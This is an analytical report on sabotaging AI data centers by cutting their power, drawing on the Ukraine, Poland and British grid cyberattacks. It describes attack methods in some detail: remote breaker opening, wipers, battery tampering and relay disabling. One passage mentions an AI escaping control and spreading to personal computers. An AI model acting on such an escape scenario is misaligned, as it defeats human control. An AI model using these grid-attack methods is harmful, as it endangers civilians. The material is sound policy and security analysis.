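# Cutting power to halt AI data centers: what attacks on electricity grids show

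## The idea of stopping AI compute by cutting its electricity

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for deterrence between states that compete to build very capable artificial intelligence (AI). Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, published it in March 2025 in a paper titled *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, and that states can hold one another back by threatening to sabotage such projects before they finish. The obvious target is the AI cluster, a large set of linked AI chips that train or run models as one system, but *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists "nearby power plants" as targets for overt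 cyberattacks.

They place sabotage on an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts by severity like those nuclear strategists drew up in the Cold War. Covert operations that degrade a training run (the long computation that produces a model) rank low, and physical destruction ranks high. Cyberattacks on power plants rank below physical attacks on them. The three want governments to make such ladders clear to each other in advance. They also want AI data centers located far from population centers, to spare lives if someone attacks the building. That distance protects people less when the target is a power plant, because the plant may serve customers far away.

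Power plants are a small part of the wider argument. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version for general readers that appeared the same week, describes the threatened sabotage as cyberattacks on data centers and does not mention electricity. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that AI development is easy to disrupt because data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the chip supply chain is fragile, but they did not list electricity as a weakness.

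Cutting the power is a passing suggestion, and it needs to be separated from the rest of MAIM. The direct route is to disable an AI cluster by acting on its own computers, network, cooling or building. The power route is to cut the electricity that reaches it.

### Why sabotage, and why the power supply

The case for sabotage rests on fear of what a rival could do with a long lead in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, and that nobody would be reassured by its promises of peaceful use. They expect the lead to emerge during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and advance too fast for a rival to keep up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the term "trampling" for the outcome foreign governments would dread, in which the leading state uses its advantage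 to threaten another country's survival. A government that believes this could happen has a reason to act before the rival succeeds, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation.

Whether states would behave this way is guesswork, but Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the odds in three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a probability of about 70 percent that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone gets superintelligence, about 60 percent that China then responds with attacks that set American AI back by at least six months, and about 60 percent that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives a probability of roughly 25 percent that all three happen.

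Sabotage could also enforce a limit that states had agreed on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Article XII lets a party act against anyone, member or not, if credible evidence shows they are developing superintelligence in breach of the limits. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council come before force. The permitted measures include cyber sabotage and "physical disablement of specific facilities or assets directly enabling AI development". The draft doesn't make clear whether a power station counts. Its definition of AI hardware includes power supplies, but lists them with networking and cooling equipment, so it probably means equipment inside the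 data center. Parties are also supposed to minimize harm to civilians and essential services, though only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and a blackout would make that difficult.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) apply the same idea differently in an appendix on emergencies in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They consider an AI system that has escaped human control and spread to personal computers, and they suggest research into last-resort measures, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid. They see no such need for an AI that is still confined to data centers, because shutting those down is technically fairly simple. This is true for a government that can send officials to the site, but cutting the power is mainly of interest to foreign states, which have no such access.

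Cutting a data center's power looks milder than bombing it because the chips survive, nobody in the building dies, and the attacker can in principle let the power come back once the rival complies. The attacker might also use a cyberattack instead of missiles. Delaney observes that states already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of their rivalry, while a missile strike on another country's civilian AI project is far outside accepted conduct. His ranking of possible attacks puts damage to a data center's grid connection near the bottom, as unattributed sabotage, and missile strikes on grid infrastructure two steps higher, just below tactical nuclear weapons.

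Cutting power may be a less mild option than it seems. Hendrycks and Khoja, arguing that deterrence can work without precise red lines, cite American generals who have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Critical infrastructure means the systems a state designates as essential to its society, and the power grid is a standard example. The host government may or may not give a data center that status. An attacker who chooses the grid to look restrained could therefore be choosing the target that the victim has already warned against attacking.

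### How electricity reaches a data center

Generators in a power station produce electricity at a moderate voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current along a wire. PNNL's *The Grid*, a primer from a US national laboratory, describes the electricity's route from there to buildings. First, a substation, a site where equipment changes the voltage and switches power between lines, raises the voltage for the transmission lines, sometimes to hundreds of thousands of volts. Near the place of use, another substation lowers it to tens of thousands of volts and passes the electricity to the distribution network, where smaller transformers lower the voltage again for each building.

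Stepping the voltage up and down saves energy. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current. The heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so the loss falls to a hundredth.

Where a data center connects to the grid depends on its size. Most customers get their power from feeders, the lines leaving a distribution substation, but some draw it directly from transmission lines, according to the engineering site Practical Engineering. Feeders commonly run at 4,000 to 35,000 volts, according to *Power Grid*, a guide from the engineering association IEEE. A feeder can carry a few tens of megawatts at most. A large AI cluster draws hundreds of megawatts, so it generally needs a connection at transmission voltage and its own substation.

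Where the power is cut affects who else loses it. Cutting a line that serves only one data center may leave its neighbors unaffected. Equipment further upstream is shared, so disabling it either cuts power to homes and hospitals as well or causes no lasting outage, because operators reroute the power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the Electricity Grid Works* describes American transmission lines as highly interconnected in order to provide that redundancy.

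"Nearby power plants" are an odd choice of target because a plant's output goes into a common pool unless it has its own line to the data center. PNNL explains that the grid stores little energy, so operators must match supply to demand continuously. When one plant fails, they raise output at others. They disconnect customers only if they run short, and the data center may not be among those customers. With on-site generation, meaning power plants at the data center that supply it in normal operation, the cluster depends directly on the plant, so an attack on the plant comes close to being an attack on the site.

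The main equipment along the way consists of transformers, circuit breakers and protection relays. A transformer changes the voltage, using coils of wire around a steel core. A circuit breaker is a switch strong enough to interrupt the current in a power line, and operators can usually close it again without any repair. A protection relay detects faults and triggers breakers to open, which happens often even on a healthy grid. If a tree falls on a line, for instance, current surges through the fault, and the relay opens the breaker within a fraction of a second, before the heat damages anything.

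Operators monitor and switch this equipment from a distance through a control system, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Instruments in the substations send readings to a control room, where staff see which lines carry power and how much, and send commands back. *Preparing for Evolving Cybersecurity Threats Facing the U.S. Electric Grid* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that these systems can open and close circuit breakers and increasingly allow remote access. GAO's *Electricity Grid Cybersecurity* (2021) adds that the control systems of local distribution networks also connect to business networks, which gives intruders more ways in.

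Remote switching lets a utility's staff isolate a fault and restore service without sending out a crew, as IEEE's guide describes. An intruder who gains the operator's level of control can use it to cut off customers' power.

### Opening a switch or destroying a machine

An open breaker and a wrecked transformer can cause the same blackout in the first minute, but the blackouts take different amounts of time to end.

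If someone has opened a breaker and the control system still works, an operator can check that the line is safe and close the breaker again, perhaps within minutes. If the intruder has also disabled the control system, staff can no longer monitor or switch the equipment remotely, and crews have to drive to the substations and operate it by hand. Restoring power this way is likely to take hours. The 2015 and 2016 cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid were of this kind. In its 2023 guide to industrial control security, NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that operators plan for such a failure by preparing to step down from full automation to an "emergency" mode and then to fully manual operation.

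Large power transformers are hard to replace because they are custom-built and few factories make them. Roll Call's *Transformers Expose Limits in Securing U.S. Power Grid* (2014), citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that they can weigh up to 800,000 pounds (about 360 metric tons) and that shipping one from overseas can take weeks or months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (2015), high-voltage units make up less than 3 percent of American transformers but carry 60 to 70 percent of the country's electricity. Even so, losing a transformer does not always cause a long blackout, since operators may be able to route power around it.

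In practice, cyberattacks have mostly opened switches and physical attacks have mostly destroyed machines. However, NIST warns that false commands can also damage equipment, and that interference with protection systems could endanger "costly and difficult-to-replace equipment". Conversely, a physical attack that brings down a line may cause damage that a crew can repair in days. The MAIM ladder ranks attacks on power plants by the means used, with code below explosives, but recovery time depends on the attack's effect.

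Opening breakers is reversible and comparatively mild, which is its main advantage over bombing, but the outage tends to be short because it is easy to reverse. An attacker who wants the power off for months will probably have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace. Such an attack loses the reversibility that made cutting power seem mild, and if other customers share the equipment, they may go without power for as long as the AI cluster does.

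### Four conditions

For the power route to stop an AI project, or slow it enough to count, four things have to be true together.

1. **The power goes off.** The attacker has to interrupt the supply that actually feeds the cluster, in spite of the grid's alternative paths. This may be the easiest condition for a capable state. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* finds that the hard part of a grid cyberattack causing $100 billion in damage is coordinating action against dozens to hundreds of targets, and that the most capable states may already be able to do it. One data center is a far smaller job, though a national AI effort may run on many.

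2. **It stays off.** The utility's staff begin restoring supply as soon as they understand what has happened, and they practice for it. The attacker needs damage that outlasts their efforts, or the ability to cut the power again each time it returns.

3. **The site cannot replace it.** Data centers keep backup power, batteries and generators that carry a site when the grid fails, and some have on-site generation that never depended on the grid at all.

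4. **The lost time matters to the project.** Developers save checkpoints, copies of a training run's state from which the run can resume, so an outage need not wipe out the work already done. What it takes away for certain is the time until the machines run again.

How much time the rival must lose depends on what the attacker wants. Delaney counts sabotage as successful only if it delays the rival by at least six months. Hendrycks and Khoja think an attack can be useful even if the rival carries on, because it communicates alarm, shows a willingness to go further and pushes the rival to move money from research to defenses. A ten-hour blackout might be enough to send that signal, but it is less than a four-hundredth of the delay Delaney requires.

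## The 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid

The first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack happened in Ukraine on 23 December 2015, when hackers opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies. About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours, depending on the place. On 17 December 2016, a second attack shut down a transmission substation north of Kyiv for a little over an hour.

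### The attack of 23 December 2015

The three companies, Prykarpattyaoblenergo, Kyivoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo, deliver electricity to homes and businesses in the regions around Ivano-Frankivsk, Kyiv and Chernivtsi. The intruders entered their networks long before the blackout, though estimates of how long vary. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) estimates more than six months. E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, and it prepared the report with specialists from the SANS Institute, a security training organization. *When the Lights Went Out* (2016), by the consultancy Booz Allen, estimates nearly a year. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) traces the intrusion to a deceptive email that reached Prykarpattyaoblenergo in May 2014, 575 days before the blackout.

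The estimates differ mainly because they count from different starting points. Similar emails went to railways, broadcasters and government offices across Ukraine, and investigators never established which of them, if any, gave the attackers a route to the breakers. The safest minimum estimate is six months.

The intruders probably spent most of those six months studying their targets. E-ISAC considers this long reconnaissance a greater achievement than any of the software. The three companies ran three different control systems, and the intruders had to learn to operate each one. E-ISAC also judges with high confidence that the intruders tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment. The six months of work produced a blackout of six hours at most. A government that wanted to cut a rival's power during a crisis would need to start preparing long before the crisis.

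It is still unclear why the attackers chose these three companies. E-ISAC could not tell whether they broke in to cause a blackout or thought of one after they had broken in. They may simply have attacked where they had the best access. An attacker who wants to stop one particular AI cluster has to break into whichever company supplies it, and the attempt may fail. The campaign against these three companies also reached three other Ukrainian organizations without disrupting their operations.

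The blackout began at about 3:30 p.m. The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a public alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Operators saw their cursors move by themselves and open one breaker after another. Their keyboards and mice no longer worked, and in several cases the intruders had changed the passwords.

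People caused the blackout by giving ordinary switching commands through the power companies' own control software, according to E-ISAC, which rejects early press reports that blamed malware. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* explains why malware that merely disabled computers could not have cut the power. When a local grid's control system fails, the breakers stay in whatever position they were in, so the grid keeps delivering electricity until someone opens them.

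The intruders instead used the malware to slow the recovery. Near the end of the attack they ran a wiper, a program that erases data or disables the machine it runs on, on computers in the control rooms and the companies' offices. They also ruined devices that carry commands to the substations, so that repairing the control room would not be enough to restore remote switching. Thousands of telephone calls flooded at least one call center. E-ISAC first thought the attackers were trying to hide the extent of the blackout, but later thought it more likely that they wanted to frustrate customers.

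The intruders also targeted the companies' own computer rooms. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a longer, restricted-circulation alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, describes how the intruders tampered with backup batteries. At one company, half an hour before they opened the first breaker, they set the main data center's power to shut off several hours later. At another, they cut off an internal telephone server, and staff lost contact with regional offices and substations.

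Backup batteries are meant to keep servers running through a blackout, so the intruders switched off the power supply inside the building. They used this direct method on the computers they most wanted to disable. The utility's server rooms were far smaller than an AI cluster, but a larger site has more backup power to overcome.

### How many substations lost power

Published accounts give 27, 30 or more than 50 substations. Most of the disagreement has an explanation.

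The figure of 30 substations comes from one company, Kyivoblenergo, which told its customers that the intruders had disconnected seven substations at 110,000 volts and 23 at 35,000 volts, cutting off 80,000 customers. Later writers have applied the number to the whole attack. *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, a retrospective by the industrial security company Dragos, gives 30 substations for all 225,000 customers who lost power.

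The figure of more than 50 covers all three companies. It comes from ICS-CERT, whose team traveled to Ukraine and interviewed staff at six organizations. Idaho National Laboratory also uses this figure.

E-ISAC gives a figure of "at least 27" for the three companies together, although the same document lists 30 at Kyivoblenergo alone. A footnote describes 27 as the public number and probably too low. E-ISAC may not have been allowed to use the better count, because ICS-CERT had put it in the restricted alert eleven days earlier and left it out of the public version. The original source of the 27 figure is unclear.

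More than 50 is therefore the best figure, though it rests on interviews. The American team could not examine the technical evidence independently. The SANS specialists who worked on E-ISAC's analysis saw some of it, including malware samples, and rated the attack as confirmed, the highest grade on their scale.

### Restoring power by hand

To restore power, operators took the compromised control systems offline, and crews went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers themselves. Kyivoblenergo reported that the intrusion ran from 15:30 to 16:30 and that every customer had power again by 18:56. SANS put full restoration across the three companies at three to six hours.

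The utilities had no plan for an attack of this kind. ICS-CERT attributes the quick recovery to their experience of running the network by hand. It also helped that the attackers had damaged almost no equipment that carries current. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the main losses were the communications devices and the hard drives that the wiper had disabled. The breakers still worked, and a person standing next to one can close it without a computer.

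Manual operation probably also prevented a second blackout, because an intruder cannot open a breaker from a distance once it stops responding to remote commands. An attacker who wanted to keep a site without power by cutting the supply each time it returned would have lost that ability as soon as the crews took over.

ICS-CERT and SANS both doubt that crews elsewhere would do as well. American utilities rely more on automation, and SANS warns that companies that do may be unable to restore large parts of their system by hand. Ukrainian crews needed six hours, and a less practiced company might take longer. However, the Ukrainians had to restore more than 50 substations. A data center with its own grid connection depends directly on far fewer, and a utility could send its first crew there.

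Normal remote control took much longer to return. When ICS-CERT updated its alert on 7 March 2016, 75 days after the attack, all three companies were still working under constraints. Idaho National Laboratory reported that they still could not operate substation breakers remotely more than two months after the attack. Neither the companies nor the manufacturers could repair the ruined devices, which had to be replaced. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, July 2016) reported that the hardest-hit companies had spent months in "manual mode" because they did not trust their networks, but it gives no date for a full return to normal.

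During those months the customers had electricity, but the companies had to staff substations and could not monitor their networks as well. E-ISAC therefore rates the attack as low in its effect on Ukraine's power system, but supposes that the companies would rate it high or critical. An AI cluster on one of these networks would have been back on grid power the same evening. The lasting damage would have affected it only if an ordinary fault had occurred and the company had been slower than usual to fix it.

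The attackers may never have wanted a long blackout. Booz Allen thinks they meant to send the Ukrainian government a message and did not expect a lasting benefit. Vlad Styran, a Ukrainian security specialist, told Sobczak and Behr that it was a demonstration of power or perhaps a field test: "If the goal was to make harm, the targets would be completely different." But the attackers did go to considerable trouble to obstruct the recovery, and ICS-CERT believes that was why they wiped systems and ruined devices. Even so, the blackout lasted only six hours. To prolong it, they would have had to damage the power equipment itself, which somebody seems to have tried to do a year later.

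### The attack of 17 December 2016

The second attack hit a higher level of the grid, the transmission network. At 23:53 on a Saturday, Ukrenergo, the state company that runs the network, lost its substation at Petrivtsi, a village north of Kyiv. According to company figures reported in UNIAN's *Serious power failure reported in Kyiv region over weekend, reasons named*, the outage cut 144.9 megawatts of load at Kyivenergo, which supplied the capital, and 58 megawatts at Kyivoblenergo, one of the companies attacked in 2015. A pumped-storage power plant, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, lost the supply for its own equipment.

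The total loss was about 203 megawatts. Vsevolod Kovalchuk, the acting head of Ukrenergo, told Reuters that this was about a fifth of Kyiv's consumption at night, according to UNIAN, and called such a blackout "very, very rare". That would put the city's consumption at roughly 1,000 megawatts. Since 58 of the lost megawatts belonged to the regional company, the city itself probably lost nearer a seventh of its demand.

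A single large AI cluster can draw as much power as the entire 2016 blackout cut off. The 2016 attack is a closer match than the 2015 one for cutting power to an AI data center, both in the amount of power and in the kind of substation. It is also fairly good evidence that the first condition can be met, since it showed that a capable attacker can cut off a load of this size at transmission level.

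The 2016 outage was short. Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016) quotes Kovalchuk's account from the following day. Staff switched the equipment to manual, began restoring supply 30 minutes later and finished within an hour and a quarter. This was faster than in 2015, as would be expected, since crews had to deal with one substation rather than dozens.

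As in 2015, remote control was still disrupted after the power came back. Ukrenergo put all its sites with automatic control systems under local control until the official investigation was over. The company gave no date for that, so it is unclear how long the sites stayed under local control.

Ukrenergo at first considered both equipment failure and hacking as possible causes. Kovalchuk soon told a reporter that he was "99 percent" certain the outage was a deliberate attack. In January 2017 the security company ISSP, which had investigated the outage, also concluded that it was deliberate and linked it to the 2015 blackout, UNIAN reported.

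Researchers later identified the malware, known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE. In 2015 the attackers had opened the breakers through the operators' screens, but this program could send the switching commands itself. Greenberg (2019), in *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, writes that the hackers used it to open every circuit breaker at the station. Dragos finds it worrying that the program's makers understood substations and protection relays, and did not merely adapt a tool for attacking office computers. The automation did not prolong the outage, because the crews had the same job as the year before and did it faster.

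### The attempt to damage equipment

The attackers used a purpose-built program, yet the blackout lasted only an hour. *Industroyer*, Haji's case summary in an online guide to cyber law, records one early explanation, that the attack was a proof of concept. In 2019 Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, proposed a more alarming explanation, that the blackout was only the first stage of an attack on the equipment and that the later stage failed.

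SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* sets out his reasoning. The program first opened the breakers and cut the power. A wiper then deleted files the control system needed, which would push staff toward restoring power by hand, as the regional companies had done in 2015. Meanwhile, another tool was supposed to disable protection relays. If crews closed the breakers while the relays were disabled, nothing would interrupt an excessive current in time, and it could wreck the equipment.

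The best evidence is the relay tool and its place in the attack sequence. Dragos describes the disabling of protection as the final phase of the attack. Relays protect equipment by opening breakers, and by then the breakers were already open. Disabling the relays would therefore add nothing to the blackout, and it makes sense only if the attackers were thinking about what would happen when someone closed the breakers again. Slowik also points to the scale of the attempt, which targeted hundreds of control devices, many more than an experiment would seem to need.

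The attempt failed because errors in the code kept the tool from disabling the protective relays, and because the attackers gained control of fewer systems than they had intended. The relays were still working when Ukrenergo's crews closed the breakers, and the equipment survived.

Slowik acknowledges that even better code might not have caused the damage. Transmission networks have other safeguards that might have prevented it, and disabling a relay does harm only if excessive current flows through the equipment while the protection is down. If everything had worked, he thinks the outage might have lasted "months or longer", but that is a guess about an event that never happened. The attempt to disable the relays is much more certain, since the tool exists. The motive is less certain than the attempt but more certain than the length of the outage, because Slowik inferred it from the order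 of the steps and no other explanation fits that order as well.

If he is right, the attackers were counting on operators to restore power quickly by hand, as they had in 2015. A utility that knows about this tactic has a reason to check its protection before closing any breaker. Those checks take time, so even a failed attempt could make later blackouts somewhat longer.

Had the 2016 attack succeeded, the damage would have been serious and irreversible, because homes and businesses in part of Kyiv and a power plant's own machinery all depended on that one substation.

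### What the blackouts did to people

Sources describe the conditions during the 2015 attack but give few measurements of harm. Sobczak and Behr report that the weather was unusually mild. Highs that day were in the 50s Fahrenheit (10 to 15 degrees Celsius) across much of the country, whereas Kyiv averages about 28 degrees Fahrenheit (−2 degrees Celsius) in December. Hospitals and important government buildings routinely kept generators. People in the affected areas were used to losing power, after years of rationing in the 1990s and more recent trouble from the war in the east.

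All of this makes serious harm less likely, but the accounts by E-ISAC and ICS-CERT don't measure it. They give numbers of customers, substations and hours, with no tally of deaths, injuries or lost business. The number of people affected is also uncertain, because the 225,000 are customers, meaning households and businesses with a connection, and a household usually has more than one person. Some later accounts, including the Dragos retrospective, report 225,000 people, which is probably too low.

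The figures for 2016 are even less well supported. The only estimate, in Tucker (2016), *Ukrainian Power Company “99% Certain” Blackout Result of Cyber Attack*, is that between 100,000 and 200,000 people were affected, and such a wide range suggests that nobody counted. The blackout began around midnight and ended a little after one in the morning, when most people would have been asleep.

The two attacks are a poor guide to the effects of a long blackout. Both outages were short, and the longer one fell on a warm December day in places that were prepared for it. Six hours without power in normal December cold, or where hospitals had no generators, could have done much more harm.

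### Who was responsible

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia almost immediately, but others took longer. In September 2016 Booz Allen still found no conclusive proof that Russia was behind the first attack, although the attackers had used a Russian internet provider and the flood of telephone calls had come from inside Russia. Criminals had used the same family of malware before, but Booz Allen thought a political motive more likely because the intruders had spent months on an operation that earned them no money. E-ISAC declined to name anyone, reasoning that defenders could learn from the attack without knowing who was behind it.

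In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over a series of operations that included both attacks on the grid. The US Department of Justice says the defendants acted for Russia's strategic benefit and also attacked Ukraine's finance ministry and treasury. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, identifies the group as the GRU's Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm. In July 2021 the US government updated its public alert on the 2015 attack to attribute it to Russian state hackers.

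An indictment does not prove guilt, but the attribution is now about as firm as public attributions of cyberattacks get. The same hackers attacked Ukrainian infrastructure again in 2022.

Nearly five years passed between the first blackout and the charges. Whether such a delay matters to a state that uses sabotage as a threat depends on whom it wants to convince. The victim has to understand the threat, and Ukraine decided within days who was responsible. Allies and courts want proof, and the attacker can deny responsibility for the years it takes to produce it. That deniability may be a drawback for an attacker who wants to deter openly, because a rival who is unsure who cut the power cannot tell whose demands to meet.

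### The two attacks compared

The second attack used more advanced tools against a more important part of the grid but caused a shorter blackout. Investigators reported the size of the first blackout mainly in customers affected and the second in megawatts, so the table doesn't show which was larger.

| | 23 December 2015 | 17 December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the blackout | About 225,000 customers | About 203 megawatts |
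| Time to restore power | 1 to 6 hours | About 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Time to restore control systems | More than two months; exact date unclear | Local control for the length of the investigation; exact date unclear |
| Physical damage | Ruined communications devices and disabled computers; little damage to the grid itself | No reported damage to power equipment; the probable attempt failed |

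## Cyber operations against power systems since 2022

Sandworm, the GRU unit that caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, attacked the country's grid again within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Four cyber operations against power systems since the invasion have enough public detail to compare: two in Ukraine in 2022, one in Poland in December 2025 and one in Britain in July 2026. Only the second Ukrainian operation is confirmed to have caused an outage, which probably lasted less than a day.

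### The attempt of April 2022

In 2022, attackers targeted a Ukrainian energy company with high-voltage substations. *Industroyer2* (2022), an analysis by ESET, the Slovak security company that helped with the response, identifies the main weapon as a new version of Industroyer, the program that opened circuit breakers north of Kyiv in 2016. The attackers had scheduled it to run on 8 April. They also planted data-wiping programs for three operating systems, which an ESET researcher told AP would have seriously hindered the recovery.

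The attackers wanted to cause a large blackout on a Friday evening, as people were coming home from work. Ukraine's deputy energy minister, Farid Safarov, said 2 million people would have lost power. That is probably several times as many as in 2015, even allowing for the 2015 figure counting customers rather than people. But it is an official's wartime estimate, and it does not include how long the outage would have lasted. The plan combined opening breakers with wiping computers, as in 2015, so crews would probably have gone out and restored power by hand again.

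Defenders found the malware in time. According to AP, the hackers disrupted one component of the control system at one station, and nobody lost power. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said "it looks that we were very lucky" but would not explain how the defenders had found the malware.

Accounts differ on whether the attack failed completely. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia attempts to hack Ukrainian energy provider* reports that, according to leaked Ukrainian government documents, the hackers temporarily shut down nine substations. The Council on Foreign Relations (2022) also notes reports of damage at substations, which Ukrainian authorities denied.

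Both versions could be partly true. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described two waves of attacks on the company, as quoted in The Record's *Researchers find new malware variant after stopping attack on Ukrainian energy provider*. The first wave may have achieved more than the second. A substation can also go offline without a blackout if operators route power around it. The official version, that nobody lost power, is better supported, though a government at war has good reason not to publicize an enemy's success.

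### The outage of October 2022

Six months later Sandworm did cut the power. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes the security company Mandiant's investigation of the attack. The hackers had entered the victim's network by June 2022. On 10 October they sent commands through the control system, and an unplanned outage followed. The investigators could not recover the commands, which were most likely meant to open circuit breakers.

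Mandiant did not publish the location, the length of the outage or the number of people affected, and it may not know the last two. Russia launched a mass missile strike the same day, including on the victim's city, and Ukraine's grid operators responded with emergency shutdowns lasting several hours. "We are not able to disentangle all of the events," Nathan Brubaker of Mandiant said in The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes*. The only public figure for the length of the outage is less than a day, from SC Magazine, citing the news site CyberScoop. There is no public account of how the company restored the power.

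The hackers may have had their tool ready up to three weeks before they used it. Proska and colleagues take this to suggest that the hackers were waiting for a particular moment. The missile strikes are an obvious candidate, but the investigators say they lack the evidence to judge whether anyone coordinated the cyberattack with the strikes. If someone did, it is hard to see what practical benefit Russia gained, since parts of the city were going to lose power that day anyway. John Hultquist, Mandiant's chief analyst, thought the aim was psychological, according to SC Magazine.

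Two days after the outage, the hackers released a wiper only on the victim's office computers. If the outage really lasted less than a day, the wiper came too late to prolong it, unlike the one in 2015. Proska and colleagues find it odd that the hackers didn't use the wiper on the control system, where they had been trying to remove their traces. They suggest that different people or teams had failed to coordinate.

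### Poland, 29 December 2025

The attacks in Poland were the broadest of the four operations. The targets were at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attacks came during snowstorms and low temperatures just before New Year's Eve. The January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, calls them purely destructive and compares them to arson.

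At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the equipment that connects each site to the local grid operator. The operators could no longer monitor or remotely control the farms, but the farms kept generating. As in Ukraine in 2015, losing remote control did not by itself interrupt the power supply. At two sites the attackers also disabled protection relays, which the 2016 attackers had tried and failed to do, but no damage to power equipment followed.

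CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at the farms. It also calculates that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. A national blackout would have required bigger targets, so the attackers either wanted something smaller or attacked the sites they could reach.

The attackers spent longer on the large heat and power plant, where suspicious network activity began in March 2025. They took a particular interest in its industrial controls. On 29 December they launched data-wiping malware, which started on more than 100 machines before security software stopped it from overwriting more data. They tried a modified version the same day, but it also failed. The Hacker News reports that CERT Polska believes the attackers meant to interrupt the heat supply, but the plant kept delivering heat.

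The attackers got further at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Poland's prime minister said in January that the attacks had hit two heat and power plants, according to The Hacker News (2026), but details about the smaller one came out only in August, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The plant's steam turbine and the system that treats its process water stopped at about 7 a.m. Staff began the recovery at about 7:30, but the intruders stayed in the network until after 10. No customers lost heat or electricity.

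The staff recovered quickly by resetting the affected controllers and reloading their programs from backups, but this also erased the controllers' logs. At the time, they assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, because maintenance was under way at the plant. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the others that day, and it then needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

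Such confusion would be a problem for a state that uses sabotage as a warning, because a target that mistook the attack for a contractor's error would miss the warning until somebody explained it.

### Who attacked Poland

CERT Polska and the security companies that studied the attacks all attribute them to Russia but name different agencies. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers the attackers used largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which The Hacker News describes as linked to the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The group has long been interested in energy companies, but this would be the first destructive attack publicly attributed to it.

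ESET and Dragos each attributed the attack to Sandworm, a GRU unit, with moderate confidence. ESET cited similarities between the wiper used in Poland and one that it confidently attributes to Sandworm, as well as Sandworm's earlier operations against Polish energy companies. It also knew of no other group that had used wipers against targets in the European Union. CERT Polska saw some of the same similarities but found them too general to determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

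The two sides may be identifying different people, since the servers are evidence of who broke in and the wiper is evidence of who wrote the destructive software. ESET itself suggested that another group working with Sandworm might have carried out the preparatory stages. That would reconcile the two findings, but there is no direct evidence of such a partnership. For now, nobody has a strong case about who wrote the wiper, but CERT Polska has the stronger case about the intrusion because it relies on the attackers' actual connections.

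The disagreement matters less to a government deciding how to respond than to people who track these groups, because both agencies answer to the Russian state.

### The British generator, July 2026

In August 2026 the *Telegraph* reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The government acknowledged an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said that the wider energy system had never been at risk (Irish Times, 2026). Michael Shanks, the energy minister, called it a cyber incident but did not name the plant (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*).

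The other details are less firmly established. Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports* cites the *Telegraph* and the *Financial Times* for both the four-day duration and the Iranian link. Cybersecurity Dive writes that officials confirmed both, but the government statement it quotes mentions neither. Stan (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*, notes that Britain has not formally attributed the attack. Iran did have a motive, because Britain was letting the United States fly what it called defensive missions against Iran from British bases, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards had called any base used against their country a legitimate target.

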